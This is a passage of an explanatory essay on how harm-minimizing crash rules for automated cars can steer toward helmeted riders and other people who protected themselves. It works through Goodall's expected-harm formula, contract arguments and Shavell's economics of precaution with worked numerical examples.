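# When harm-minimizing AI shifts costs onto people who protected themselves

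## How a system that minimizes harm decides who is hit

Some automated systems have to choose who bears an unavoidable harm. A self-driving car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer, and so choose whom it hits. The obvious instruction is to take the path expected to do the least harm. Since 2014, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued over an awkward consequence of that instruction, which is that the car may steer toward people who protected themselves because they are likely to be hurt less.

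In the helmet case, an automated car must strike one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The people in the car are about equally safe either way. The rider without a helmet is more likely to die if hit, so a car that minimizes harm swerves into the rider who wore one for protection.

The case goes back to Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia. His *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) uses it to show what can go wrong when a car simply minimizes damage. A companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), reaches the same result by comparing the financial costs of injuries. Brain damage is expensive and a helmeted rider is less likely to suffer it, so a car that minimizes costs hits the helmeted rider. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, discusses the case in *Why Ethics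 Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) and warns that riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, and that buyers might turn away from car brands known for safety, such as Volvo and Mercedes-Benz.

### Goodall's formula

Goodall gave the instruction "do the least harm" an exact form. For each path still open to it, the car computes

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

X stands for one path or, strictly, for the set of outcomes it could lead to. Each x is one of those outcomes, such as a death, a broken leg or a dented door. Its severity, s(x), is a number that is higher for worse outcomes, and P(x|X) is its probability if the car takes that path. Σ means adding up severity times probability over all the outcomes. The total is the path's *expected harm*, and the car takes the path with the lowest total.

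Goodall calls this a primitive version. He illustrates the problem it addresses with an example adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a bus veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge and have a severe crash alone, hit the bus head-on in a crash that is moderate for both vehicles, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past works only if the bus returns to its own lane, which is unlikely. Otherwise, both vehicles have a severe crash. A car that considered only the best possible outcome would try to squeeze past, but one that weighed each outcome by its probability would do so only if the bus were likely enough to return to its lane.

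Goodall thought the probabilities in the formula were the greater technical challenge, but that the severities were harder morally because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reviews risk measures from newer research on how automated vehicles plan their movements, and these also combine uncertainty and severity.

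The worked example below uses the helmet case. Its numbers are invented, except that the difference in the risk of death between riders with and without helmets is based on a real estimate. *Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016), a law review article, cites US government estimates that a helmet reduces the risk of death by at least 22% and the risk of brain injury by at least 41%.

| Outcome | Severity | Probability if the car hits the helmeted rider | Probability if the car hits the other rider |
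|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Serious injury | 30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Minor injury | 5 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The sum is 39 + 13.5 + 0.8 = 53.3 for the helmeted rider and 50 + 12 + 0.5 = 62.5 for the other rider, so the car hits the helmeted rider.

The result does not depend on the particular severity scores. The helmet shifts probability from worse outcomes to milder ones, so any scale that ranks death above serious injury and serious injury above minor injury gives the same answer. The size of the helmet's benefit doesn't matter either. This helmet lowers the risk of death by about a fifth, yet the car hits its wearer every time the choice comes up. The same would happen with a much flimsier helmet, because the rule picks the option with the lowest total harm, however small the difference.

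### Who else the formula picks out

Goodall offers two parallels. If injury is likely, a car that must hit one of two others would hit the one with the better safety rating. If the car counts harm in dollars, using insurers' damage estimates, it would hit the cheaper one. He writes that many people would find this unfair, partly because "those who paid for safety are targeted" while people who did not pay escape. This objection fits the well-rated car and the helmet, but it fits the cheaper car poorly, since its owner may have paid nothing for safety and suffers only because the car is worth little.

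It is also hard to tell which car protects its occupants better. Gurney imagines a car choosing whether to hit a 2015 Mercedes E-Class sedan or a 2011 Jeep Liberty, each carrying only a driver. The Mercedes had a top award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that crash-tests cars. The Jeep had no award and a poor score for injuries to the driver's torso in the side test. But the institute warns that larger, heavier vehicles generally protect people better, so a light car with an award may protect its occupants less than a heavy car without one. A car that chose by ratings alone could therefore hit the Mercedes and cause more harm than hitting the Jeep would.

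The formula includes some differences that nobody chose. Goodall quotes figures from the crash researcher Leonard Evans showing that, when two drivers collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as a driver of 20. A car that could estimate age and sex from faces would therefore steer toward men and the young. It would also steer away from drunk drivers, who are twice as likely to die as sober ones. Using age and sex raises questions of discrimination, but people cannot respond to the rule by becoming older, as they can by taking off a helmet or drinking.

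### Terms

A *forced choice* is a situation in which some harm is certain and the system can only decide who bears it. In an *ordinary accident*, such as when a rider skids on gravel or a driver runs a red light, no system chooses among victims. A helmet helps its wearer in ordinary accidents whatever rule the cars follow. Better sensors would not eliminate unavoidable crashes. Goodall describes a car waiting at a traffic signal, surrounded by other cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car cannot avoid some kind of collision, however well it works. Whether the software in real vehicles ever chooses among victims is a separate question.

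*Precaution* is anything a person spends money or effort on to make harm less likely or less severe. A helmet makes a crash less severe, while good brakes or a long gap behind the truck ahead make one less likely. The harm-minimizing rule treats these differently. It doesn't consider hitting a rider whose long gap keeps them out of the car's reach. If a helmeted rider is within reach, the car is more likely to hit them because the rule expects the helmet to reduce the harm.

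Protection makes a rider more likely to be hit only if the car can detect it. *Visible protection* is protection that whoever allocates the harm can detect before choosing. A camera might detect a helmet but would miss a back protector under a jacket, so the back protector reduces injury without making the rider more likely to be hit. The *diversion effect* is how much a person's own visible protection changes their chance of being the victim. Suppose two riders without helmets look alike to the car and it picks between them at random, so each has an even chance of being the victim. If one puts on a helmet, that rider's chance rises to one and the other's falls to zero.

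People can also respond to danger by reducing their *activity level*, which is how much they do the dangerous thing, as distinct from how carefully they do it. A motorcyclist who expects cars to swerve toward riders with helmets could ride without one, which is a change in care, or keep the helmet and ride fewer miles, which is a change in activity level.

*Moral hazard* means taking less precaution because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a person with theft insurance stops locking the door. The helmet problem resembles this, because a rider who goes without a helmet is spared when the car must choose whom to hit, and someone else is hit instead. The difference is that the car shifts the injury itself, rather than the cost of a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper about AI agents whose mistakes software can easily undo, also describes *risk compensation*,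 the much-debated tendency of people with seat belts or better brakes to take more risks. That doesn't fit the helmet problem, since risk compensation starts with people who feel safer, and the helmeted rider has a reason to feel less safe.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Critics of the harm-minimizing rule often raise several objections together. In one paragraph, a motorcyclist writing for Zócalo Public Square notes that helmeted riders are more likely to survive, objects that penalizing people who wear helmets is unfair, and describes "perverse incentives" that would tempt the writer to ride without one. Lin asks in a single sentence how well such a design serves justice and public policy. Considering these objections separately is useful because a rule can do well on one count and badly on another.

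The rule lowers harm by 9.2 points in the worked example. It will lower harm in every forced choice where the car's estimates are right, because all it does is choose the option with the lowest estimated total.

Whether hitting the helmeted rider still lowers harm once people adapt depends on how many of them change their behavior. Gurney compares two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that judges conduct by how much happiness it produces. An act utilitarian judges each act separately and would hit the helmeted rider. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would do the most good if society accepted it. Gurney expects a rule utilitarian to reject a rule of hitting helmeted riders because it would give people a reason to stop wearing helmets.

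The distinction is sound, but Gurney assumes the change in behavior and does not measure it. If hardly any riders changed their habits, a rule utilitarian could agree with the act utilitarian. Many riders could change, since by Gurney's figures 55% of motorcyclists in US states without a helmet requirement wore one anyway. But a rider who gives up the helmet also loses its protection in every ordinary accident, which is a strong reason to keep wearing it. Goodall does not consider changes in behavior when he writes that hitting the car with the higher safety rating would maximize overall safety, though most people would call it unfair. His claim about overall safety is true of the cars on the road today but may not be true of the cars people buy once they know the rule.

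The rule raises a question of fairness even if no rider changes a habit because of it. Riders without helmets would still fare better in crash after crash, and Goodall counts this against the rule because one group consistently benefits while another loses. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, similarly argues that automated driving might reduce the total number of crashes by shifting danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists, so fewer crashes would not necessarily mean fairer outcomes. People disagree about what would be fair in the helmet case. Lin mentions readers who would hit the rider without a helmet because they consider that rider the reckless one.

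Few people seem to want a car to hit a rider because that rider is wearing a helmet. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) asked readers of a robotics news site, who are not a representative sample of the public, whether a car should hit a rider with a helmet or one without. Only 2% chose the helmeted rider, and 10% chose the other. The most popular answer, at 45%, was that the car should brake and leave the rest to chance, and another 30% thought it should not be able to detect helmets at all. Respondents were more willing to choose the less harmful option when the car had to hit either an SUV or a compact car. In that case 20% chose the SUV, which Robohub presents as the option that does the least harm. Asked about unavoidable crashes in general, 52% favored minimizing overall harm by spreading it between pedestrians and passengers, so many supported the principle but would not apply it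 to helmets. The pollsters guessed that the two cases differed because driving a compact car breaks no law, whereas the helmeted rider has the moral high ground over the one without a helmet.

### Five positions

The answers people give, or could give, fall into five positions, some of which overlap. For example, a person who worries about incentives may conclude that cars should ignore helmets.

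1. Minimize harm: in a forced choice the system should pick the option with the lowest expected harm, counting each person's protection, and this is what "the harm-minimizing rule" means from here on.
2. Preserve incentives: the rule should not make precaution a bad bargain, even if that means accepting more harm in some crashes.
3. Treat the careful fairly: it is wrong to load harm onto people because they protected themselves, whether or not anyone changes their behavior as a result.
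4. Ignore protection: the system should follow a *protection-blind rule*, which leaves out of the choice any protection that people have chosen for themselves.
5. Compensate whoever the system hits: the car should go on minimizing harm, and someone should then pay the victim for the loss.

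## The case for minimizing expected harm

Noah Goodall, whose helmet example became a standard objection to minimizing harm, still included harm minimization in the plan for deploying automated cars that ends his 2014 paper. In the plan's first phase, the cars follow rules that reward minimizing "global damage". Goodall suggested starting from rules that most people accept, such as that injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and "vulnerable users should be protected foremost". He wanted the rules to be public so that carmakers could not build in too much protection for their own vehicles.

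That list already contains much of the case for the harm-minimizing rule, since the rider without a helmet is the more vulnerable of the two.

### Once the crash has begun

The car chooses after each rider has decided whether to wear a helmet, so its choice can't change that decision. In the worked example above, a car that spares the helmeted rider raises the victim's risk of death from 39% to 50%. Over a hundred such crashes, that means eleven more deaths, five fewer serious injuries and six fewer minor ones. Anyone who would spare the helmeted rider has to justify those eleven deaths. Sparing helmeted riders might encourage others to wear helmets later, or it might be necessary to treat careful people fairly, but neither reason makes any of those hundred crashes less harmful.

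This argument is hard to answer for a single crash. But people design crash software in advance and with many possible situations in mind, as the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out (cited in Hübner and White, 2018, *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*). If riders know the software's rule, it could affect whether they wear helmets. So anyone defending the rule also needs a reason to adopt it in advance for everyone.

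### The contract argument

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller offered such a reason in 2017. They defended a *mandatory ethics setting*, a single rule for unavoidable crashes that the state requires in every automated car. The alternative is a *personal ethics setting*, which lets each person choose. Their argument is contractarian, meaning it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would agree to it. Hübner and White reconstruct it as follows.

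1. Suppose people can choose between a selfish setting, which protects the car's occupants above all else, and a setting that minimizes harm to everyone.
2. The selfish setting is better for each person whatever the others choose. If other cars minimize harm, a selfish car takes advantage of them. If other cars are selfish, a car that minimizes harm leaves its own occupants exposed.
3. Even people who would sacrifice themselves for a greater number don't want to be exploited, so they eventually switch to the selfish setting too.
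4. Everyone is then worse off than if everyone had minimized harm. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which choices that are best for each person separately produce a result that is worse for all of them. Self-interested people would therefore want the state to impose one rule.
5. Nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash, so each person should treat every position as equally likely. The rule that gives such a person the best prospects is the one that minimizes total harm.

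Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's article, gives an example with three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 if the cars must minimize harm and 1.5 if they are selfish. The second figure makes sense if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to decide. A selfish car would then kill one person half the time and two people the other half. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people faces a one-in-two risk of death with selfish cars and a one-in-three risk with cars that must minimize harm.

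The last step of the argument has a well-known ancestor. Hübner and White compare it to the economist John Harsanyi's defense of utilitarianism, which imagines a person with an equal chance of occupying any of N positions in a society. If U<sub>i</sub> is how well off the person in position i is, the chooser's expected utility is

Σ (1/N × U<sub>i</sub>) = (Σ U<sub>i</sub>) / N

The right-hand side is the average utility of the whole group, so someone who could be anyone in the group looks after themselves by raising the average. Gogoll and Müller apply this reasoning to harm, and Bracanović quotes their resulting maxim in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

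Other contract theorists use a different test. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben, based on John Rawls's idea of choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides one's own position. Leben thinks people behind the veil would choose *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a car could hit either one person with an expected harm of 60 or two people with an expected harm of 50 each, it would hit the one under the harm-minimizing rule and the two under maximin. In the helmet case, both rules favor hitting the rider with the helmet, provided that maximin compares the expected harm to each victim. The worst-off person faces an expected harm of 53.3 if the car hits that rider and 62.5 if it hits the rider without a helmet.

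### Riders who know whether they wear helmets

The contract argument depends on people not knowing their position. Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi imposed this ignorance as a moral requirement, to make the choice fair. Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact, because nobody can foresee their place in a future crash. That is plausible for many details, such as which lane a motorcyclist will be in, but motorcyclists generally know whether they wear a helmet.

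The table uses the same invented numbers as before. It shows the harm a rider can expect in a forced choice between one rider with a helmet and one without.

| What the car does | Rider who could be either | Rider who always wears a helmet | Rider who never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the helmeted rider | 26.65 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Hits the other rider | 31.25 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Picks at random | 28.95 | 26.65 | 31.25 |

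A rider who could turn out to be either the helmeted or the unhelmeted one does best if the car hits the helmeted rider, which fits the contract argument. But a rider who always wears a helmet does worst under that rule and has no self-interested reason to accept it, so the agreement is no longer unanimous.

A defender could follow Harsanyi and require people to reason as if they did not know their own habits. This restores the result but loses part of the appeal of Gogoll and Müller's argument, which was that it relied on self-interest and needed no particular moral theory. The revised argument needs the moral premise that people should ignore their own precautions when they choose a rule, and a careful rider can reasonably dispute that premise.

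A better defense is that helmeted riders benefit from harm minimization over the whole range of crashes. They are sometimes pedestrians or passengers, and even on their motorcycles they are better off among cars that minimize harm than among cars that protect only their occupants. So they have good reason to want a mandatory rule. But they would do better still under one that minimized harm without considering who wears a helmet. The contract argument therefore supports a common rule more strongly than it supports including helmets in that rule.

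Even people who don't know their position would want to know how riders will respond to the rule. The figure of 26.65 is based on one rider still wearing a helmet. If the rule led both riders to go without helmets, each would have an even chance of being hit and an expected harm of 31.25, and both would also lose their protection in ordinary accidents.

Real people have not embraced the contract either. In surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, which Hübner and White discuss, most people praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to reduce casualties, but a majority would not buy one. A prisoner's dilemma would produce that pattern. But a majority also objected to regulations requiring such cars, which is a problem for Gogoll and Müller because they rely on regulation to solve the dilemma. Bonnefon's team warned that a legal requirement could delay automated cars and so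 cause more deaths than it prevented. These surveys concerned sacrificing passengers, so they are weak evidence of what people think about the helmet case.

Hübner and White mainly object that the same reasoning would justify far too much. They compare it to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill randomly chosen healthy people and use each person's organs to save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, yet most people find the scheme unacceptable. Hübner and White would therefore add protection for people not involved in the crash, but they still consider minimizing harm appropriate among those who are. Bracanović rejects any setting that chooses between lives, even one that citizens have voted for, because a majority can be morally wrong.

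### What burglary adds

A separate argument for directing harm toward people who can better withstand it comes from research on crime. Legal scholars and economists have often called a precaution wasteful if it only moves a crime from one victim to another, since it costs money without reducing crime. Mikos (2006), in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime*, argues that moving a crime can benefit society because the same crime hurts some people much more than others. The theft of a ring, for example, may hurt its owner more if the ring is an heirloom. Mikos borrows the term "eggshell" from tort law, where it describes a person whose unusually thin skull makes an ordinary blow disastrous.

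He imagines a town of 100 residents with ten burglaries a year. A burglary costs the victim $10,000, or $30,000 if the victim is one of the town's ten fragile residents. For $1,500, anyone can buy an alarm that keeps burglars away and a sign advertising it. A fragile resident has a 10% risk of being burgled, an expected loss of $3,000, and so buys the alarm. Each of the other residents has an expected loss of $1,000, which rises to $1,111 once the burglars concentrate on them, but the alarm still isn't worth its price.

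There are still ten burglaries, but their expected total cost falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The alarms cost $15,000, so the town is $5,000 better off. Mikos leaves open whether it is fair that the sturdier residents now suffer all the burglaries.

The central point also applies to automated cars, where moving an unavoidable injury from a fragile person to a sturdy one can be a real gain even if the number of victims stays the same. But a burglar alarm makes its owner less likely to be a victim, while a helmet makes its wearer more likely to be one under the harm-minimizing rule. The helmet does reduce the injury, whereas the alarm does not reduce the loss if a burglary happens anyway.

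Mikos's argument also relies on people knowing their own weaknesses. He argues that those with the most to lose buy the most protection, so burglars who avoid alarms spare fragile people without knowing who they are. The same tendency could mislead a car. A motorcyclist with an old head injury has more reason than most to wear a helmet. The car can detect the helmet but not the injury, so it may underestimate the harm of a collision and steer toward someone Mikos would want to spare.

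The argument has limits even for burglary. Mikos notes that some fragile people can't afford protection, and that when governments require or subsidize a precaution, the people who have it are no longer necessarily those with the most to lose. Helmet laws have the same effect, since a rider may wear a helmet only to obey them. Mikos also describes a domino effect, in which each new alarm pushes burglars toward the remaining houses until their owners buy alarms too. Under the harm-minimizing rule, helmets would create the opposite pressure. If one of two riders puts on a helmet, the car would hit that rider instead of the other, who then has even less reason to wear one.

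### Chosen and unchosen vulnerability

The case for minimizing harm is strongest when nobody chose the difference between the possible victims. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians of the same age, one of whom has brittle bones. Hitting the sturdier one does less damage. Nobody will acquire brittle bones to be spared, and the sturdier pedestrian did not pay for stronger ones. Mikos mentions, but doesn't endorse, a further argument about crime: because fragile people suffer more from the same crime, letting them shift some of it onto others might make the overall burden more equal.

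Some people would still call this discrimination. In 2017 a German government commission published guidelines for automated driving. Its fourteen members were philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research organization, lists a ban on distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The ban stops a car from treating a disabled person's life as worth less, but it also stops the car from sparing a pedestrian because she has brittle bones, which is the kind of fragility for which the case is strongest. The case is more doubtful for people who are fragile because they lack equipment such as helmets, which the list does not mention.

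Age is less straightforward than illness. A rule that counts all deaths equally spares a 70-year-old driver rather than a 20-year-old, because the 20-year-old is less likely to die in the crash. But the 20-year-old has roughly four times as many years left to live, so a rule that counted years of life lost could spare the younger driver instead.

The case for sparing riders without helmets is much more contested than the case for sparing people with brittle bones. Riders without helmets could usually have protected themselves at modest cost. The case is contested because sparing them means injuring someone who did take the trouble, and it may encourage others to go without. A defender can fairly say that a fractured skull is just as bad for someone who chose to ride without a helmet, and that death is a grossly excessive penalty for that choice.

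The distinction is also hard for a car to apply, because it might detect that someone lacks protection but have no way to determine why. Someone may drive an old car with poor crash protection because it is all they can afford, and a child may be unbelted because a parent was careless. Pedestrians and cyclists choose to travel without a metal shell, but few people would call that careless.

### If forced choices are rare

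Defenders respond to the worry about incentives by arguing that forced choices may be too rare to affect anyone's behavior. A helmet counts against its wearer only when an automated car can't avoid hitting someone, could hit either a helmeted rider or someone who would be hurt more, and can tell them apart in time. If that almost never happens, a sensible rider will still wear a helmet for protection in ordinary accidents. Many riders may never think about the car's rule.

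Gogoll and Müller consider a similar incentive in a note to their article. A car that minimizes harm would hit one person rather than two, so people might share cars to avoid being the target, or even pay others to ride with them. They think more car-sharing would not be bad, and that paying for company is highly unlikely to matter.

The reply works better for dramatic life-and-death choices than for everyday driving. In *Die heikle Herausforderung, Maschinen Moral beizubringen*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues consider such dilemmas very unlikely, though not impossible with millions of automated cars on the road. They expect cars to make milder trade-offs more often, exposing one group of people to slightly more risk and another to slightly less. If cars routinely gave helmeted riders a little less room, for example, riders would have more reason to notice.

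A rule that considers helmets will also save few lives if cars hardly ever have to choose between a rider with a helmet and one without. Even a small drop in helmet use could then outweigh the benefit.

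## The objection that the rule punishes precaution

The motorcyclist in Zócalo Public Square who thought of riding without a helmet had a reason to do so but no figures, and Lin did not estimate how many riders would do the same. How tempting it is to ride without one depends on how often forced choices happen compared with ordinary accidents, how much the helmet helps and how many other riders wear one. Economists worked out how to combine such quantities long before automated cars, because households face a similar problem when deciding whether to put bars on their windows.

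### Iron bars and hidden safes

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, considered a large number of identical households that thieves might enter. A household that spends x on protection, when every other household spends x′, chooses x to minimize

p(x|x′) s(x) + x

The first part is the expected loss, where p(x|x′) is the chance that a thief enters the house and s(x) is how much the thief then takes. The second part is the cost of the protection.

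Spending more can help in two ways. Iron bars take time to saw through, so a thief who enters anyway may leave with less. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls this the *theft reduction effect*. A thief who sees the bars may also try another house, which is the diversion effect. The household keeps spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of the two together:

−p<sub>1</sub>(x|x′) s(x) − p(x|x′) s′(x) = 1

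Here p<sub>1</sub> is the rate at which the household's risk changes when it alone spends more, and s′(x) is the rate at which the loss changes. For burglary both rates are negative, so the minus signs make both terms gains. The first term is the diversion effect and the second is the theft reduction effect.

Suppose a household has a 10% risk of a burglary that would cost it $5,000, an expected loss of $500. For $40 it can buy a device that would cut the loss from a burglary to $4,500. If the device is hidden, the risk stays at 10% and the expected loss falls to $450, so the household gains $50 for its $40. If burglars can see the device and it lowers the risk to 8%, the expected loss falls to $360, so the household gains $140 for the same $40. But if burglars preferred protected houses and the device raised the risk to 12%, the expected loss would rise to $540, and the household would refuse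 the device even if it were free.

Shavell compares visible protection, which diverts thieves to other targets, with hidden protection, such as a safe they can't see from the street. People spend less on hidden protection because it has no diversion effect. He had no reason to consider protection that attracts harm, since burglars don't look for houses with bars.

### Protection that attracts harm

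A harm-minimizing car checks whether people are protected. In Shavell's expression, let p be the chance that something hits a motorcyclist and s the injury that follows. A helmet still lowers s, but when the car has to choose between two riders, a visible helmet raises its wearer's p, so p<sub>1</sub> is positive and the diversion term becomes a loss. The rider therefore buys less protection than someone whose protection the car ignores.

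Shavell has two standards for judging whether this is too little protection. The first is what households would choose if they acted together. They would count a *deterrence effect*, because if everyone bought a safe, theft would pay less and thieves would do less of it. A single household doesn't count this effect, since its own safe hardly affects thieves in general. The second standard is what is best for society as a whole, and in his analysis the only benefit of protection that counts there is deterrence. He treats stolen goods as a transfer that leaves the thief richer by what the victim loses, so the waste lies in the thieves' effort and the cost of protection.

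Neither complication applies to helmets, because they don't deter unavoidable crashes and nobody gains what an injured rider loses. Without deterrence, and if all riders are alike and protect themselves equally, the best level of protection is the point where the last bit added reduces injury by just enough to cover its cost. A rider chooses that level unprompted if cars ignore helmets, but chooses less if cars minimize harm, because more protection then makes cars more likely to divert crashes toward that rider.

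Shavell assumes that thieves judge protection with some error, so a household's risk changes gradually as it adds bars. If thieves judged perfectly, they would never burgle a house with slightly better bars than its neighbors, and every household would try to stay just ahead. Households might then never settle on a common level of protection. A car that compared riders perfectly would start the opposite race, with each rider wanting slightly less protection than the next. Shavell mentions that the economist Ivan P'ng avoided the problem by letting households randomize, so that some are better protected than others. Riders could settle into a similar mix.

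The sign change also affects whether people reveal their protection. Shavell notes that car owners have a reason to advertise a hidden alarm with a window decal, but that if people without alarms could get the decal too, thieves would soon learn nothing from it. Under the harm-minimizing rule, riders would instead gain by disguising their helmets, if they could. The car's estimates of harm would become less accurate as more riders succeeded.

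### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much protection riders would give up. It is not Shavell's, and its helmet is more effective than the one in the earlier tables.

A crash does 100 units of harm to a rider without a helmet and 60 to a rider with one. In a year, each rider has a chance r = 0.01 of an ordinary accident and a chance q = 0.01 of being one of two riders in a forced choice. This value of q is far too high to be realistic, but it makes the effect easy to see. If the two riders look alike to the car, it is equally likely to hit either one. The money and discomfort of wearing a helmet for a year add up to c = 0.15, on the same scale as the harm. A share m of riders wear helmets, and nobody receives compensation for an injury.

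In ordinary accidents, a helmet saves its wearer 40r, or 0.4 a year. In a forced choice, its effect depends on the rule and sometimes on the other rider.

| Rider's expected harm in a forced choice | With a helmet | Without a helmet | Effect of the helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection-blind rule | 30 | 50 | Saves 20 |
| Harm-minimizing rule, other rider has no helmet | 60 | 50 | Costs 10 |
| Harm-minimizing rule, other rider has a helmet | 30 | 0 | Costs 30 |

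Under the protection-blind rule, the car tosses a coin every time. A helmet therefore gives its wearer a net benefit of 40r + 20q − c = 0.45 a year, so everyone wears one. Each rider's yearly total of expected harm and helmet cost is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05.

Under the harm-minimizing rule, a rider who puts on a helmet swaps an even chance of 100 for a certain 60 when the other rider has none. When the other rider has a helmet, the swap is from complete safety to an even chance of 60. Averaged over the riders one might meet, the loss is 10 + 20m, so the helmet is worth

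40r − q(10 + 20m) − c = 0.15 − 0.2m

The net gain from wearing a helmet is positive while few riders wear one and negative once most do. If half of them wear one, a rider without a helmet gains 0.05 by starting to wear one. If all of them do, a rider gains 0.05 by stopping. Helmet use settles at 75%, where riders are equally well off with or without one. A rider with a helmet then bears 0.6 in ordinary accidents, 0.375 in forced choices and 0.15 for the helmet. A rider without one bears 1.0 in ordinary accidents and 0.125 in forced choices. Both totals are 1.125, which is 0.075 more than under the protection-blind rule.

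So the rule that does the least harm in every crash leaves every rider worse off over the year, including those who ride without helmets. If 75% of riders wore helmets under either rule, the harm-minimizing rule would lower the average cost to 1.125, from 1.1625 under the protection-blind rule, a saving of 0.0375. But helmet wearing falls from 100% to 75% under the harm-minimizing rule, which adds 0.1125, three times the saving.

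*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026), a study of cars that warn one another about accidents by radio, finds a stable mix of careful and reckless drivers in a similar way. Each driver compares the expected costs of the two styles. Careful drivers regret their caution if no accident happens, and reckless drivers suffer a greater loss if one does. If an accident is three times as bad as the regret, a driver without warnings is indifferent between the two styles when the chance of an accident is one in four. The helmet example relies on the same kind of balance, and on the same strong assumption that people know the odds and act on them. Whether real people respond so precisely would have to be measured.

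### Who gains from a helmet

Burglar bars protect their owner partly by shifting the risk of burglary to the neighbors. Van Ypersele and Hotte revisited Shavell's question in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime* and concluded that visible protection always harms other people. Under the harm-minimizing rule, by contrast, a rider's helmet benefits other riders.

Suppose one more rider puts on a helmet at the 75% mix. If the car must hit either that rider or a bareheaded one, the new helmet cuts the bareheaded rider's expected harm from 50 to 0. If the other rider also wears a helmet, the other rider's expected harm falls from 60 to 30. On average, the new helmet spares the other rider 35 units of harm per forced choice, or 0.35 a year. The new wearer gains nothing overall, so a selfish rider has no reason to provide this benefit.

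These figures give harm minimization some support. When few people wear helmets, the rule makes each helmet more useful to riders as a group, because the car will hit a helmeted rider, and do less harm, if even one of the two riders wears a helmet. The difficulty is getting people to wear them. Shavell suggests that governments subsidize protection when people buy too little of it. In the example, a subsidy of just over 0.05 a year, about a third of the helmet's cost, would be enough to make everyone wear one. A helmet law that everyone obeyed would also work. Either way, both rules would cost 1.05 per rider, because the car would always be choosing between two helmeted riders by coin toss.

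### How often the choice comes up

The results above depend on forced choices being as common as ordinary accidents. If q = 0.0001, a rider has one forced choice for every hundred ordinary accidents. A helmet is then worth 0.252 under the protection-blind rule, and still 0.247 under the harm-minimizing rule even if everyone else has one. Under both rules, all riders wear helmets and the yearly cost is 0.753.

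| Chance of a forced choice (q) | Share wearing helmets under the harm-minimizing rule | Yearly cost, protection-blind rule | Yearly cost, harm-minimizing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 75% | 1.05 | 1.125 |
| 0.015 | 33% | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.025 | 0% | 1.50 | 2.25 |

With these costs, nobody gives up a helmet until q passes about 0.0083, or five forced choices for every six ordinary accidents. Helmet use then falls quickly. At 0.025 nobody wears a helmet, so the harm-minimizing car always chooses at random, as a protection-blind car would, but between riders who are all unprotected.

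The threshold is lower for weaker protection, because a weaker helmet protects its wearer less but makes the car just as likely to hit them in a forced choice. The helmet in the earlier tables reduced expected harm only from 62.5 to 53.3, so it saves its wearer 9.2 in an ordinary accident, but it adds 26.65 in a forced choice if everyone else has one. Even if that helmet were free and perfectly comfortable, riders would begin to give it up once there were about 35 forced choices for every 100 ordinary accidents. The figure for a free version of the stronger helmet is 133.

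Real riders also differ in how much they dislike helmets, so a few are always close to giving them up. At q = 0.0001, these are the riders who put the burden of wearing a helmet between 0.397 and 0.402 a year. Riders who put it lower would wear a helmet under either rule, and those who put it higher would go without one whichever rule applied. The width of the range is about 1% of what the helmet is worth in ordinary accidents, so very few riders would fall inside it. Those who did would lose little by giving up their helmets, because the helmets were barely worth wearing for them.

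This makes the incentive objection weak for rational, well-informed riders when forced choices are rare. It is stronger for riders who misjudge the odds. Suppose 25% of riders go without helmets for their own reasons. At q = 0.0001, the harm-minimizing rule then reduces harm by 0.000375 per rider per year. Each rider with the example's costs who gives up a helmet increases harm by about 0.25. If an alarming news story about cars that aim at helmets led 15 such riders in every 10,000 to give theirs up, it would cancel the rule's entire benefit.

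A helmet is also less likely to change whom the car hits when the alternative is not another motorcyclist. If the other person would suffer only 50 units of harm, the car hits that person whether or not the rider has a helmet. If the other person would suffer 120, perhaps because of old age, the car hits the rider in both cases, and the helmet reduces the rider's injuries. The helmet makes the rider the victim only when the other person's harm lies between 60 and 100. Many forced choices would fall outside that range, which is a further reason to expect the penalty to be small.

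### Riding less

A rider who resents the penalty can also keep wearing the helmet but ride less. Economists have a well-developed account of such decisions, which began with Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The paper compares two legal rules for accidents between strangers, such as drivers and pedestrians. Under *strict liability*, drivers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, but under *negligence* they pay only if they took less care than the law requires.

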